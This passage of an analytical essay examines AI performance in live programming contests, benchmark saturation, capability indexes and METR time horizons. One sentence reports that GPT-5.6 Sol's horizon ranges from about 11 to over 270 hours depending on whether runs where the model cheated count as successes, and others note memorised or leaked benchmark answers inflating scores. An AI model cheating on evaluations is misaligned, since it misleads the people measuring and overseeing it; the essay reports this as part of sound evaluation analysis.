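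Sakana AI's agent won a four-hour AtCoder heuristic programming contest in December 2025, finishing ahead of 804 human participants. Unlike most developers, Sakana AI published the resources its agent used. The agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 calls to Gemini 3 Pro, at a total cost of about $1,300. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models. After reading the agent's logs, he thought that people were still better at the part that required experimental insight, and that the agent had won through an overwhelming amount of trial and error.

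### The AtCoder finals of July 2026

For the 2026 final, the organisers chose a heuristic problem that they thought would help humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The contest ran over two days. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), entrants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions and could not submit overnight, and AtCoder computed the final ranking on inputs that nobody had seen during the contest. OpenAI's system won. Psyho said it had "completely demolished human competitors", and guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

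The algorithm division followed the next day. OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter it in 2025. In 2026 the company's system solved all five problems within the seven hours and scored 8,300 points, while the best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300. No human solved problem C or E.

AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) gives 900 points each for problems A and B, 1,500 for C, and 2,500 each for D and E, for a total of 8,300. The runner-up scored 4,300 without solving C or E, and so must have solved A, B and D. The order of difficulty was different for the AI system. It solved C, which no human solved, about as quickly as A and B, but needed about three hours for D, which at least one human solved. An AI system may therefore have different strengths and weaknesses from a person at the same rank.

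The win was less certain during the contest than the final score suggests. After two hours the system had made several failed attempts at D and E. It would still have won with 5,800 points if it had solved only one of them, but if it had solved neither it would have scored 3,300 and finished behind the runner-up. Psyho said that the AI had moved past the stage of either finding a solution quickly or being completely helpless. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. He said the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, without internet access, inside a small harness (a program that runs the model repeatedly and manages its work) that increased the computation used while solving the problems. He added that OpenAI's system could not have solved most of these problems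 six months earlier.

Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA ran a system on the problems of the August 2026 olympiad during the contest, with the same time limits, the same cap of 50 submissions and no internet. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* reports that the system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the top human score was 498.27. *Китай спечели 3 златни и 1 сребърен медал на олимпиадата по информатика* (24 Chasa, 2026) gives the same human score and reports a field of nearly 400. The olympiad did not supervise NVIDIA's run or include it in the official ranking. The researchers later ran a simpler version of the procedure five times. It averaged 521.7, but the worst run scored 495.0, slightly below the human winner.

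The table compares the main results. "Samples" are programs that a system wrote and "submissions" are those it sent to the judge.

| Date of contest | System | Contest | Human position | Attempts per problem | Time or compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2021 | AlphaCode | 10 on Codeforces, simulated | Top 54.3% on average | 10 submissions from up to 1 million samples | Contest time simulated |
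| 2023 | AlphaCode 2 | 12 on Codeforces, simulated | 85th percentile | 10 submissions from 1 million samples | Contest time simulated |
| 2024 | o1-ioi | IOI, live | 49th percentile | 50 submissions from 10,000 samples per subtask | 10 hours |
| Dec 2023–Aug 2024 | o3 | 12 on Codeforces, simulated | 99.8th percentile | 10 submissions from 1,162 samples | Speed set to the human median |
| Jul 2025 | OpenAI model | AtCoder heuristic final, live | 2nd, behind 1 of 12 people | One long optimization task | 10 hours |
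| 2025 | OpenAI system | IOI | 6th, against 330 people | At most 50 submissions | Model ensemble |
| Sep 2025 | GPT-5 and experimental model | ICPC final, live | Above every team, 12 solved to 11 | 9 submissions on the last problem | 5 hours |
| Dec 2025 | Sakana's agent | AtCoder heuristic contest, live | 1st, ahead of 804 people | 4,773 model calls | 4 hours, about $1,300 |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI system | AtCoder heuristic final, live | 1st, ahead of 12 people | Submissions 5 minutes apart or more | 2 days |
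| Jul 2026 | OpenAI system | AtCoder algorithm final, live | 1st, 8,300 points to 4,300 | Several on D and E | 7 hours, model like GPT-5.6 |
| Aug 2026 | NVIDIA's Ultra-CC | IOI problems, live but unofficial | Above the top human | 50 submissions from 1,800 samples | 10 hours, up to 760 GPUs |

### How even the steps were

OpenAI's simulated Codeforces results are the best test of the first premise, about steady steps, because one team rated all the models on the same set of contests. The table converts the percentiles to SDs as before, assuming that skill among active Codeforces users follows a bell curve.

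| System | Rating | Gain in rating | SDs from average | Gain in SDs | Share of users still ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | | −1.23 | | 89% |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 450 | 0.31 | 1.53 | 38% |
| o1 | 1673 | 415 | 1.23 | 0.92 | 11% |
| o1-ioi with selection | 2214 | 541 | 2.05 | 0.83 | 2% |
| o3 | 2724 | 510 | 2.88 | 0.82 | 0.2% |

The steps are roughly equal in rating points, but in standard deviations they shrink at first and then level off. They grow in rank, since the share of people still ahead falls by a factor of 2.3, then 3.5, 5.5 and finally 10, so progress appears to accelerate when measured by rank alone.

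The premise holds up well as far as o3 on the rating scale, the most reliable of the three scales here. But each step is from one system to another, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much training separates them. El-Kishky and colleagues say only that o3's training used significantly more compute than o1's. As Altman's logarithmic rule implies, the ratings would rise just as evenly if each step of about 500 points took ten times as much compute as the last.

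Above o3's level, the evidence is mostly placings. These are consistent with continued progress. AI systems rose from second to first in the heuristic final in a year, and from about 175th on Codeforces to behind a few dozen people by September 2025. The size of each improvement in rating points can't be determined from these placings, or from the perfect score in the algorithm final, which sets only a lower bound.

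Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench* describes a benchmark that may eventually fill part of this gap. It has 40 past AtCoder heuristic problems and converts each result to a performance value using a method similar to Elo. Since these problems have no perfect score, a system's score can keep rising after it passes the best human's.

### Better models and more attempts

o1-ioi's rating of 2214 is only partly the product of training. The extra training on code took it from o1's 1673 to 1807. When El-Kishky and colleagues rejected every program that failed the public example tests, the rating rose to 2092, and the rest of their hand-built selection procedure took it to 2214. So 134 points of the gain came from training and 407 came from writing many programs and choosing well among them.

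More attempts help in a predictable way. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

On one Codeforces problem, 53 of o3's 1,162 samples were correct, so the probability $p$ that a sample is correct is about 0.046. Ten random samples then contain a correct one with probability $1 - 0.954^{10}$, or about 0.37. A set of 1,162 almost certainly contains one, but o3 may submit only ten, so it has to find a correct one among the 1,162. It did so on this problem, using a scoring function it learned in training.

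Adding up these figures over all 102 problems shows that o3 would have solved about 46 with a single attempt at each. Ten random attempts per problem would have raised that to about 62, and ten attempts selected from 1,162 samples gave the actual 73. More than a third of the problems o3 solved therefore depended on having more than one try. On 23 problems, none of the 1,162 samples was correct, so a few more tries would hardly have helped, and a better model was the more promising way to solve them.

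At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi's score depended heavily on recognising which of its programs were good. The model wrote thousands of programs for each problem. When El-Kishky and colleagues picked 50 submissions per problem at random, the average score was 156 points. Their selection procedure raised it to 213, the official result. When the limit was relaxed to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score was 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The correct programs that earned the extra 149 points were already among the samples, and the higher limit let the olympiad's judge find them.

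o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems with only 50 submissions, chosen from 1,024 samples by the simple rule of taking those on which the model had spent the most computation. It beat o1-ioi's official score by 183 points with fewer samples, so better training more than replaced the extra submissions. El-Kishky and colleagues observed that o3 had learned to write a slow but simple program and check its fast one against it, which does some of the work of their earlier selection procedure. The comparison is retrospective, and o3 had fresher training data, but the contest took place after that data ended.

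NVIDIA's researchers most clearly separate the effect of contest training from the effect of repeated attempts. They tested a small model on the IOI 2025 problems before and after the training, scoring it on a single attempt and on the best result for each subtask from 200 attempts.

| | One attempt | Best of 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before contest training | 130 | 272 |
| After contest training | 291 | 461 |

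Training alone added 161 points, and 200 attempts alone added 142. Together they added 331, slightly more than their sum. With the judge's scores fed back into later attempts, the trained model reached 468 within the official limit of 50 submissions, which would have earned a gold medal. Nearly all of the training gain came from imitating a stronger model's worked solutions, and reinforcement learning added only 11 points. The result shows how quickly a small model can catch up, but it is weaker evidence of how the strongest models improve.

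Training also makes extra attempts more useful. AlphaCode's best version solved 21.0 percent of its validation problems with 1,000 samples each, 26.2 percent with 10,000, 31.8 percent with 100,000 and 34.2 percent with a million. Each tenfold increase in samples added only a few points, but Li and colleagues found that better models gained more from each one. NVIDIA's large model likewise led its small one by about 13 points with one attempt and by 44 with 200.

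Modern systems still seem to rely partly on brute force. NVIDIA's system used 1,800 samples where AlphaCode needed a million, but its samples were much longer. In the version that Li and colleagues describe in detail, AlphaCode could write at most 768 tokens per sample, so a million samples came to at most 770 million tokens. NVIDIA's system averaged about 84,000 tokens per answer on the 2025 problems, so 1,800 answers would come to about 150 million. The amount of text therefore fell by a factor of at most about five, even though the number of samples fell by a factor of more than 500.

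NVIDIA's team chose a weaker model that could make more attempts. Reducing the precision of the model's numbers cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4 to 52.8 percent but let it write 3.7 times as fast, which the researchers judged worthwhile for a contest with 50 submissions.

### Objections, and what the live results answer

Simulated ratings depend on guesses about how a system would have performed under a contest's time limits. If AlphaCode had worked as slowly as the rules allow, it would have placed in the top 77 percent on average instead of the top 54 percent. El-Kishky and colleagues avoided rewarding o3's speed by giving it the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. This may have scored o3 too low, but o3 also had ten submissions against the full set of tests, while human entrants see only preliminary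 test results during a contest. The 2026 AtCoder finals needed none of these adjustments because the system and the finalists worked on the same problems at the same time.

Live contests also rule out the possibility that a system has memorised the answers, which is a risk with older problems. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* compared an AI solver with olympiad contestants on three tasks, from 2022, 2024 and 2025, and the solver scored lower on each newer task. With only three tasks, the newer ones may just have happened to be harder, but the decline would also be expected if older problems had leaked into the training data.

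A live contest can't show that a system would do as well on unfamiliar kinds of problem, because the kinds used in contests are well documented. NVIDIA's team collected 22,000 problems from two decades of competitions for its training data. Human finalists also train on old problems, so this doesn't make the contest unfair.

Accurate implementation, which olympiad medalists credited for the models' success in 2025, no longer explains the top results. According to Psyho, the problems in AtCoder's algorithm final take a lot of thought but are relatively easy to implement. A system that only coded quickly and accurately would have had little advantage there. Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro have also risen. In NVIDIA's tests, the best open model, GLM 5.2, solved 83.8 percent of the benchmark's problems with one attempt, but that average includes easier problems and doesn't show how many hard ones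 the model solved.

OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder finals in both 2025 and 2026. AtCoder's contest rules limit what a sponsor could gain, since hidden tests decided the scores and any person who beat the AI and finished first would win 600,000 yen. The heuristic problem was also chosen to favour humans, which makes a rigged contest unlikely. Still, OpenAI could decide which contests to enter, and it stayed out of the algorithm division in the year when its models were too weak for it. Heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) identifies Psyho, the finalist the press quoted most, as a former OpenAI employee, so he is not entirely an outsider either. NVIDIA's result supports the claim and comes from a different company, but it was obtained without supervision.

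The live results don't resolve the objection about compute. Minaiev's description of a small harness doesn't indicate how many copies of the model ran at once or what the seven hours cost. A win over strong competitors can be fairly cheap, since Sakana's cost $1,300. NVIDIA's olympiad run used up to 760 of the company's GB300 processors over two five-hour sessions, or as much as 7,600 processor-hours for six problems. Its researchers say the result is not an equal-resource comparison with the students.

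## Benchmark saturation and the scales used instead

OpenAI's perfect score in the AtCoder algorithm final put a lower bound on its system's strength but no upper bound. Fixed benchmarks have this problem more often than contests do, because developers test successive models on the same questions until the best models answer nearly all of them correctly. After that, percentage scores barely rise as models improve, and they can't show how far a system exceeds the best human.

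### Equal gains, unequal scores

A system's score depends on the difficulty of the test as well as on the system's ability. Test designers often connect the two with a logistic curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C - D)}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of questions the system answers correctly, $C$ is its ability and $D$ is the difficulty of the test. A system whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent, and each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. The table shows the scores the formula gives for four systems, each 2 units of ability above the last, on an easy test and a hard one.

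| Ability | Score on a test of difficulty 0 | Score on a test of difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 88% |

The systems improved by the same amount each time, but the two tests give different impressions of their progress. On the easy test, the three gains are 38, 10 and 1.5 percentage points, so progress seems to be stalling. On the hard test, they are 10, 38 and 38 points, so progress looks as if it is speeding up sharply.

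Suppose the best human has an ability of 4. That person scores 98.2 percent on the easy test, so no system can lead by more than 1.8 points, however much better it is. A system with an ability of 6 scores 99.75 percent, and one with an ability of 10 scores 99.995 percent. On a test with 500 questions, the weaker system will miss about one question on average, and the stronger will almost certainly miss none. But the weaker system will also miss none about 29 percent of the time, so a single run often can't show which is better.

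An evaluator can turn a score back into an ability by solving the formula for $C$. This works well in the middle of the range, where one more or one fewer correct answer barely changes the estimate, but it fails at the top. On a 500-question test, a system with two wrong answers has an estimated ability 5.5 units above the test's difficulty. With one wrong answer the estimate is 6.2 units above, and with none it is infinite.

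Faulty questions lower the highest score a system can reach by answering correctly. If the answer key is wrong for a share $f$ of the questions, so that correct answers to them are marked wrong, the expected score is $(1 - f)p$. With 5 percent of the questions faulty, the four systems score 47.5, 83.7, 93.3 and 94.8 percent on the easy test. If an evaluator converted the last two scores into abilities without knowing about the faults, the gain would appear to be about 0.26 units instead of the true 2. A score well above 95 percent would be suspicious, because a system could reach it only by giving some of the wrong answers in the key. The most likely explanation would be that the key was in its training data.

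### When the best systems become indistinguishable

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models. The top models' scores must be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores cluster far below that ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. A stagnated benchmark may become useful again when a new training method spreads the scores out.

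Neither condition depends on human scores. Models can pass the human score and still be easy to tell apart, as they would on the hard test above if the best human had an ability of 2, or they can bunch together below it. Akhtar and colleagues left human scores out of the definition partly because many benchmarks have none, or have inconsistently measured ones.

Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the uncertainty in that gap. If the two scores are $s_1$ and $s_5$ and the test has $n$ questions, the steps are:

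$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1 - s_1) + s_5(1 - s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad \text{index} = e^{-R^2}$$

An index near 1 means that the gap is much smaller than its standard error, and an index near 0 means that the test still separates the models clearly. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2 percent and the fifth 98.2 percent. The standard error is 0.0338, so $R$ is 0.01/0.0338, or 0.2955, and the index is 0.916. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or higher high saturation and 0.9 or higher very high.

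The formula uses the square root of $n$ where the ordinary standard error uses $n$, so it treats a test of 500 questions as if it had about 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose this to keep a few enormous tests from dominating the results. With the ordinary formula, MATH-500 would have an $R$ of 1.40 and an index of 0.14, which counts as low saturation, even though a gap of 1.4 standard errors is still below the usual threshold of 1.96 for telling two scores apart. When they applied the ordinary formula to the whole sample, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, but the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore much better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding which ones are saturated.

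The index also measures only how close together the scores are. LiveBench, whose organisers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although the top models score only about 79 percent on it. The paper treats that case as stagnation.

The sample consists of 60 text-only benchmarks, mostly taken from developers' reports on their own models between January 2022 and November 2025. Of these, 29 (48 percent) had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Because the categories are so sensitive, "about half" is a rough estimate.

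Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because a larger $n$ shrinks the standard error and lowers the index even if the scores are identical.

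Several popular safeguards against saturation made no measurable difference. Benchmarks with secret questions were about as saturated as public ones, though the sample included only four with secret questions, too few to be conclusive. Benchmarks with free-form answers did no better than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed more resistant, but they were 16 months younger on average, and the advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for age. Heavily cited benchmarks were no more saturated than others of the same age. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age.

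*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the last result. In its model, a question tells systems apart best when its difficulty is close to the ability of the leading systems. The logistic curve has the same property. One more unit of ability adds about 25 points to a score near 50 percent but only about a quarter of a point near 99.75 percent, so the same question is a hundred times less informative at the top. As systems improve, only the hardest questions remain informative, and few people can write them. The paper assumes, without measuring it, that the cost of such questions rises faster and faster as they get harder. If that is right, a shortage of hard problems could hold back testing as well as training.

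### SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the 500-problem version of SWE-bench that human reviewers had screened. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined the 138 problems its models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The company concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated it "Flawed" in September.

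The problems found faulty in the audit number about 82, or 16 percent of the whole set. If the tests for these problems accepted only the original programmers' approach, someone who fixed every bug correctly in their own way would score about 84 percent. Leaked problems raise scores, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that an equally good fix would fail. Scores on this benchmark could therefore level off while models rapidly improve at coding, and a late gain could come from memorization. Akhtar and colleagues likewise use SWE-bench Verified as an example of a plateau that arises from the evaluation and is weak evidence about the models' limits.

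FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version with 43 problems, after an update that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set in September, that it then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the score to 98 percent.

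The rise from 5 to 97.6 percent took 14 months and covered nearly the whole scale. Under the logistic formula, it equals about 6.6 units of ability, more than the gap between the first and last systems in the earlier table. This conversion is unreliable, however, because the two scores come from different problem sets, and errors in the first set may have lowered the early models' scores. The final score also doesn't measure ability beyond the benchmark. Even a perfect score on 43 problems would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7 percent on new problems of the same kind. A model much stronger than Astra would get the same result, and mathematicians now learn more from problems that nobody has solved.

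Whether a benchmark counts as saturated can also depend on the harness, the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* compares two results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The same model scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own software features and 62.7 percent with a neutral one, so each score measures the model and harness together.

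### Joining many benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling of any single test by combining many. Its method comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to whole benchmarks. They predict the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

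$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

Models tested on more than one benchmark can be used to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. Suppose a model scores 88 percent on test A and 12 percent on test B, and both slopes are 1. Its ability is 2 units above A's difficulty and 2 units below B's, so B is 4 units harder than A. If an old model scored 50 percent on A and a new one scored 50 percent on B, the new model is 4 units ahead, even if they share no test. Ho and colleagues linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks this way, using 1,324 scores.

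The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. In the paper, zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of commonsense language understanding. GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, o3 has 2.51 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index uses the same kind of scale with larger numbers. Gaps are meaningful only relative to other gaps, so one can say little more than that o3 is about 87 percent of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

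The best available models gained 0.55 units a year over the whole period. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one change in slope, the change came in April 2024, with gains of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. That is a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for flagging an acceleration. Their detector also reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none.

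Later data support the faster rate. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, puts growth since April 2024 at about 15 index points a year, some 90 percent faster than before. A September 2026 update from Epoch gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 167 thirteen months later is close to that pace. So growth in the public index sped up once, in 2024, and has been fairly steady since.

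A single number hides some differences between models. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted and worse on a benchmark of geographical image questions, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the geographical benchmark. The index also has the faults of the benchmarks it combines, including wrong answer keys and a bias toward mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two halves would double its influence on the index without adding any information.

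### Task length as a scale

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its unit. Its researchers time people with suitable expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time a human expert needs strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. For each model, one can therefore fit a logistic curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

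$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs for a task, and $\beta$ sets how much each doubling of that time lowers the model's chance of success. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the model succeeds half the time, so $h$ is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The model may finish much faster or slower than a person would.

The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 80 percent. The odds there are 4 to 1, and since $\ln 4$ is about 1.39,

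$$h_{80} = h \times 2^{-1.39/\beta}$$

The 50 percent and 80 percent horizons can be far apart. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, relays METR's original figures for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These imply a $\beta$ of about 0.56. Continuing the curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of roughly 30 seconds. That extrapolation is rough, but anyone who needs dependable work should plan around a horizon much shorter than the 50 percent figure.

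Time horizons have no upper limit, but the tasks used to estimate them have a maximum length. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the data no longer show where its success rate falls to one half, and the estimate depends on the shape of the curve beyond the longest task. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses more than a hundred software tasks. METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable with that set, and it listed Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours".

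The uncertainty grows well before that point. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR has often guessed how long they would take a person. Choices in the analysis also matter more for recent models. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but barely affected older ones (METR, 2026).

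The largest difference between estimates came from how cheating was scored. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gives a time horizon of about 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. The higher figure is about 25 times the lower one, which equals about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR regarded neither figure as robust.

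METR has since lengthened its test, publishing an updated evaluation on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which models remain weaker. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about one working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. These figures are secondhand, and the human times for the new tasks are partly estimated, so the exact time horizon is less reliable than the finding that the trend has not visibly slowed.

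Horizons are much shorter on companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, puts the 80 percent horizon at about 9 minutes on tasks inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of 4 hours at the same success rate. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and that the gap between performance on benchmarks and in practice is widening.

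OpenAI's data allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing METR's kind of curve through the two points for each month gives these horizons:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
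|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 130 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is fairly close to METR's trend. The 80 percent horizon grew by less than a third. Each curve has only two points, and 80 percent lies well outside the range they cover. Still, the calculation shows how Naam's "much slower" and the steady exponential could both describe the same agents, which were getting better at long tasks faster than they were becoming reliable on short ones.

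### What a straight line on these scales means

The index rises linearly and the time horizon rises exponentially, but these are nearly the same observation. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability on their scale predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. Their frontier trend of 0.55 units a year implies that the horizon doubles about every four months. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points on the public index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon, so a rise of 14 points a year implies a similar doubling time. Agreement between the two scales is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated measurements would be.

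The published method doesn't support Naam's further claim that the index is designed to reflect exponential growth. Ho and colleagues gave the fitting procedure no release dates, compute figures or task lengths, so nothing forced the abilities onto a straight line over time. METR's horizons aren't forced onto one either, if each model has its own curve. If progress had come in bursts with long pauses between them, either scale would have shown it.

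The size of a unit on the ability scale depends on the formula's assumption of a logistic curve. Someone could stretch the upper part of the scale, bend the curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores, but the straight trend line would then curve upward. Compressing the upper part would make the same history look like a slowdown. The logistic curve is a reasonable default because it is simple and fits most benchmarks well, but no test result shows that a unit near GPT-5 is as large an improvement as a unit near GPT-4. The choice of benchmarks adds further uncertainty at the top of the scale. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since nearly all models still score close to zero on them.

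A small change in a model's reliability can produce a large change in its time horizon, even though time looks like a firmer unit. Suppose a model has a constant probability of making a fatal mistake for each minute of human work a task requires. If that probability is 1 percent, the model has a 50 percent chance of finishing a 69-minute task. At 0.5 percent the horizon is 138 minutes, and at 0.1 percent it is about 11.5 hours. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability per minute therefore multiplies the horizon by ten. The same progress would look like a curve flattening out below 100 percent on a plot of reliability, but like rapid growth on a plot of the horizon. Real models don't follow this rule exactly. Under this rule, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent one, but GPT-5's was less than a fifth.

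The slope also depends on what the model may do during the test. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning before answering. It found a 50 percent horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and a doubling time of about a year since 2019. Much of the faster growth in METR's figures may therefore come from longer reasoning and the use of tools. The overall trend is one smooth curve if those count as ordinary training progress, but a slow trend with a fast one on top if reasoning counts as a separate invention.

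Lewis (2026) is the most sceptical. In *General capability*, he argues that there is no scale of AI capability on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Without one, we can't say whether progress is speeding up or stalling. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa raises a similar worry about time horizon, his own organisation's measure. He suspects it is "too poorly defined" to show whether growth is faster than exponential, a question that can move some forecasts by two decades.

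Lewis's objection is strong against claims about the exact shape of the curve but weaker against comparisons of two periods on the same scale. If the index rose by 8 points in one year and 15 in a later one, steady progress could explain those numbers only if the scale were heavily distorted. Choosing which models to put on the chart is a harder problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's unreleased models as well as its public ones. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3.

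Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) adds that the use of AI in research could account for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam points out that part of the rise came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors, which would make Anthropic's line steeper than the industry's. thezvi concedes that the public models alone, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos, could support the view that the pace hasn't changed.

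A more direct test of the first premise, that each round of training brings steady gains, is to compare models that share a training method but differ in compute. Ho and colleagues did this for three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models. They expected ability to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, as in Altman's rule, and fitted such a line to each family. On average, ten times the compute raised ability by about 0.39 units. At that rate, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 without better algorithms would take about 500 times the compute, though estimates from the individual families range from about 190 to 6,300 times. The evidence covers only pretraining and fairly small models, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning follows the same rule.

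Neither scale measures the best human's performance. The index includes no people. METR's human times are for competent people with relevant skills, and Naam notes that a specialist in the particular field might need only a tenth as long. At METR's pace, a tenfold increase in the horizon takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. A system with a one-week horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a competent person a week. Determining whether it matches the fastest specialist, or one who does better work, requires a contest or a direct comparison on the same task.

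## Whether learning from human work limits a system to human skill

Benchmark indexes and time horizons don't compare systems with the best humans, so they can't show whether something in the training keeps systems near human skill. Pretraining might, because it trains systems to predict what people wrote. If it does, the second premise fails, because the skill of the best humans would limit how far training can go.

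### The imitation argument

During pretraining, a model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the human writer used. Suppose a question comes up many times in the data, and 60 percent of writers answer it correctly while the other 40 percent all make the same mistake. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the mistake 0.4 has an average loss of

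$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.67$$

A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of about 1.85. It would be more accurate about the subject, but training would push that probability back toward 0.6, because the objective rewards matching people's answers, including the wrong ones.

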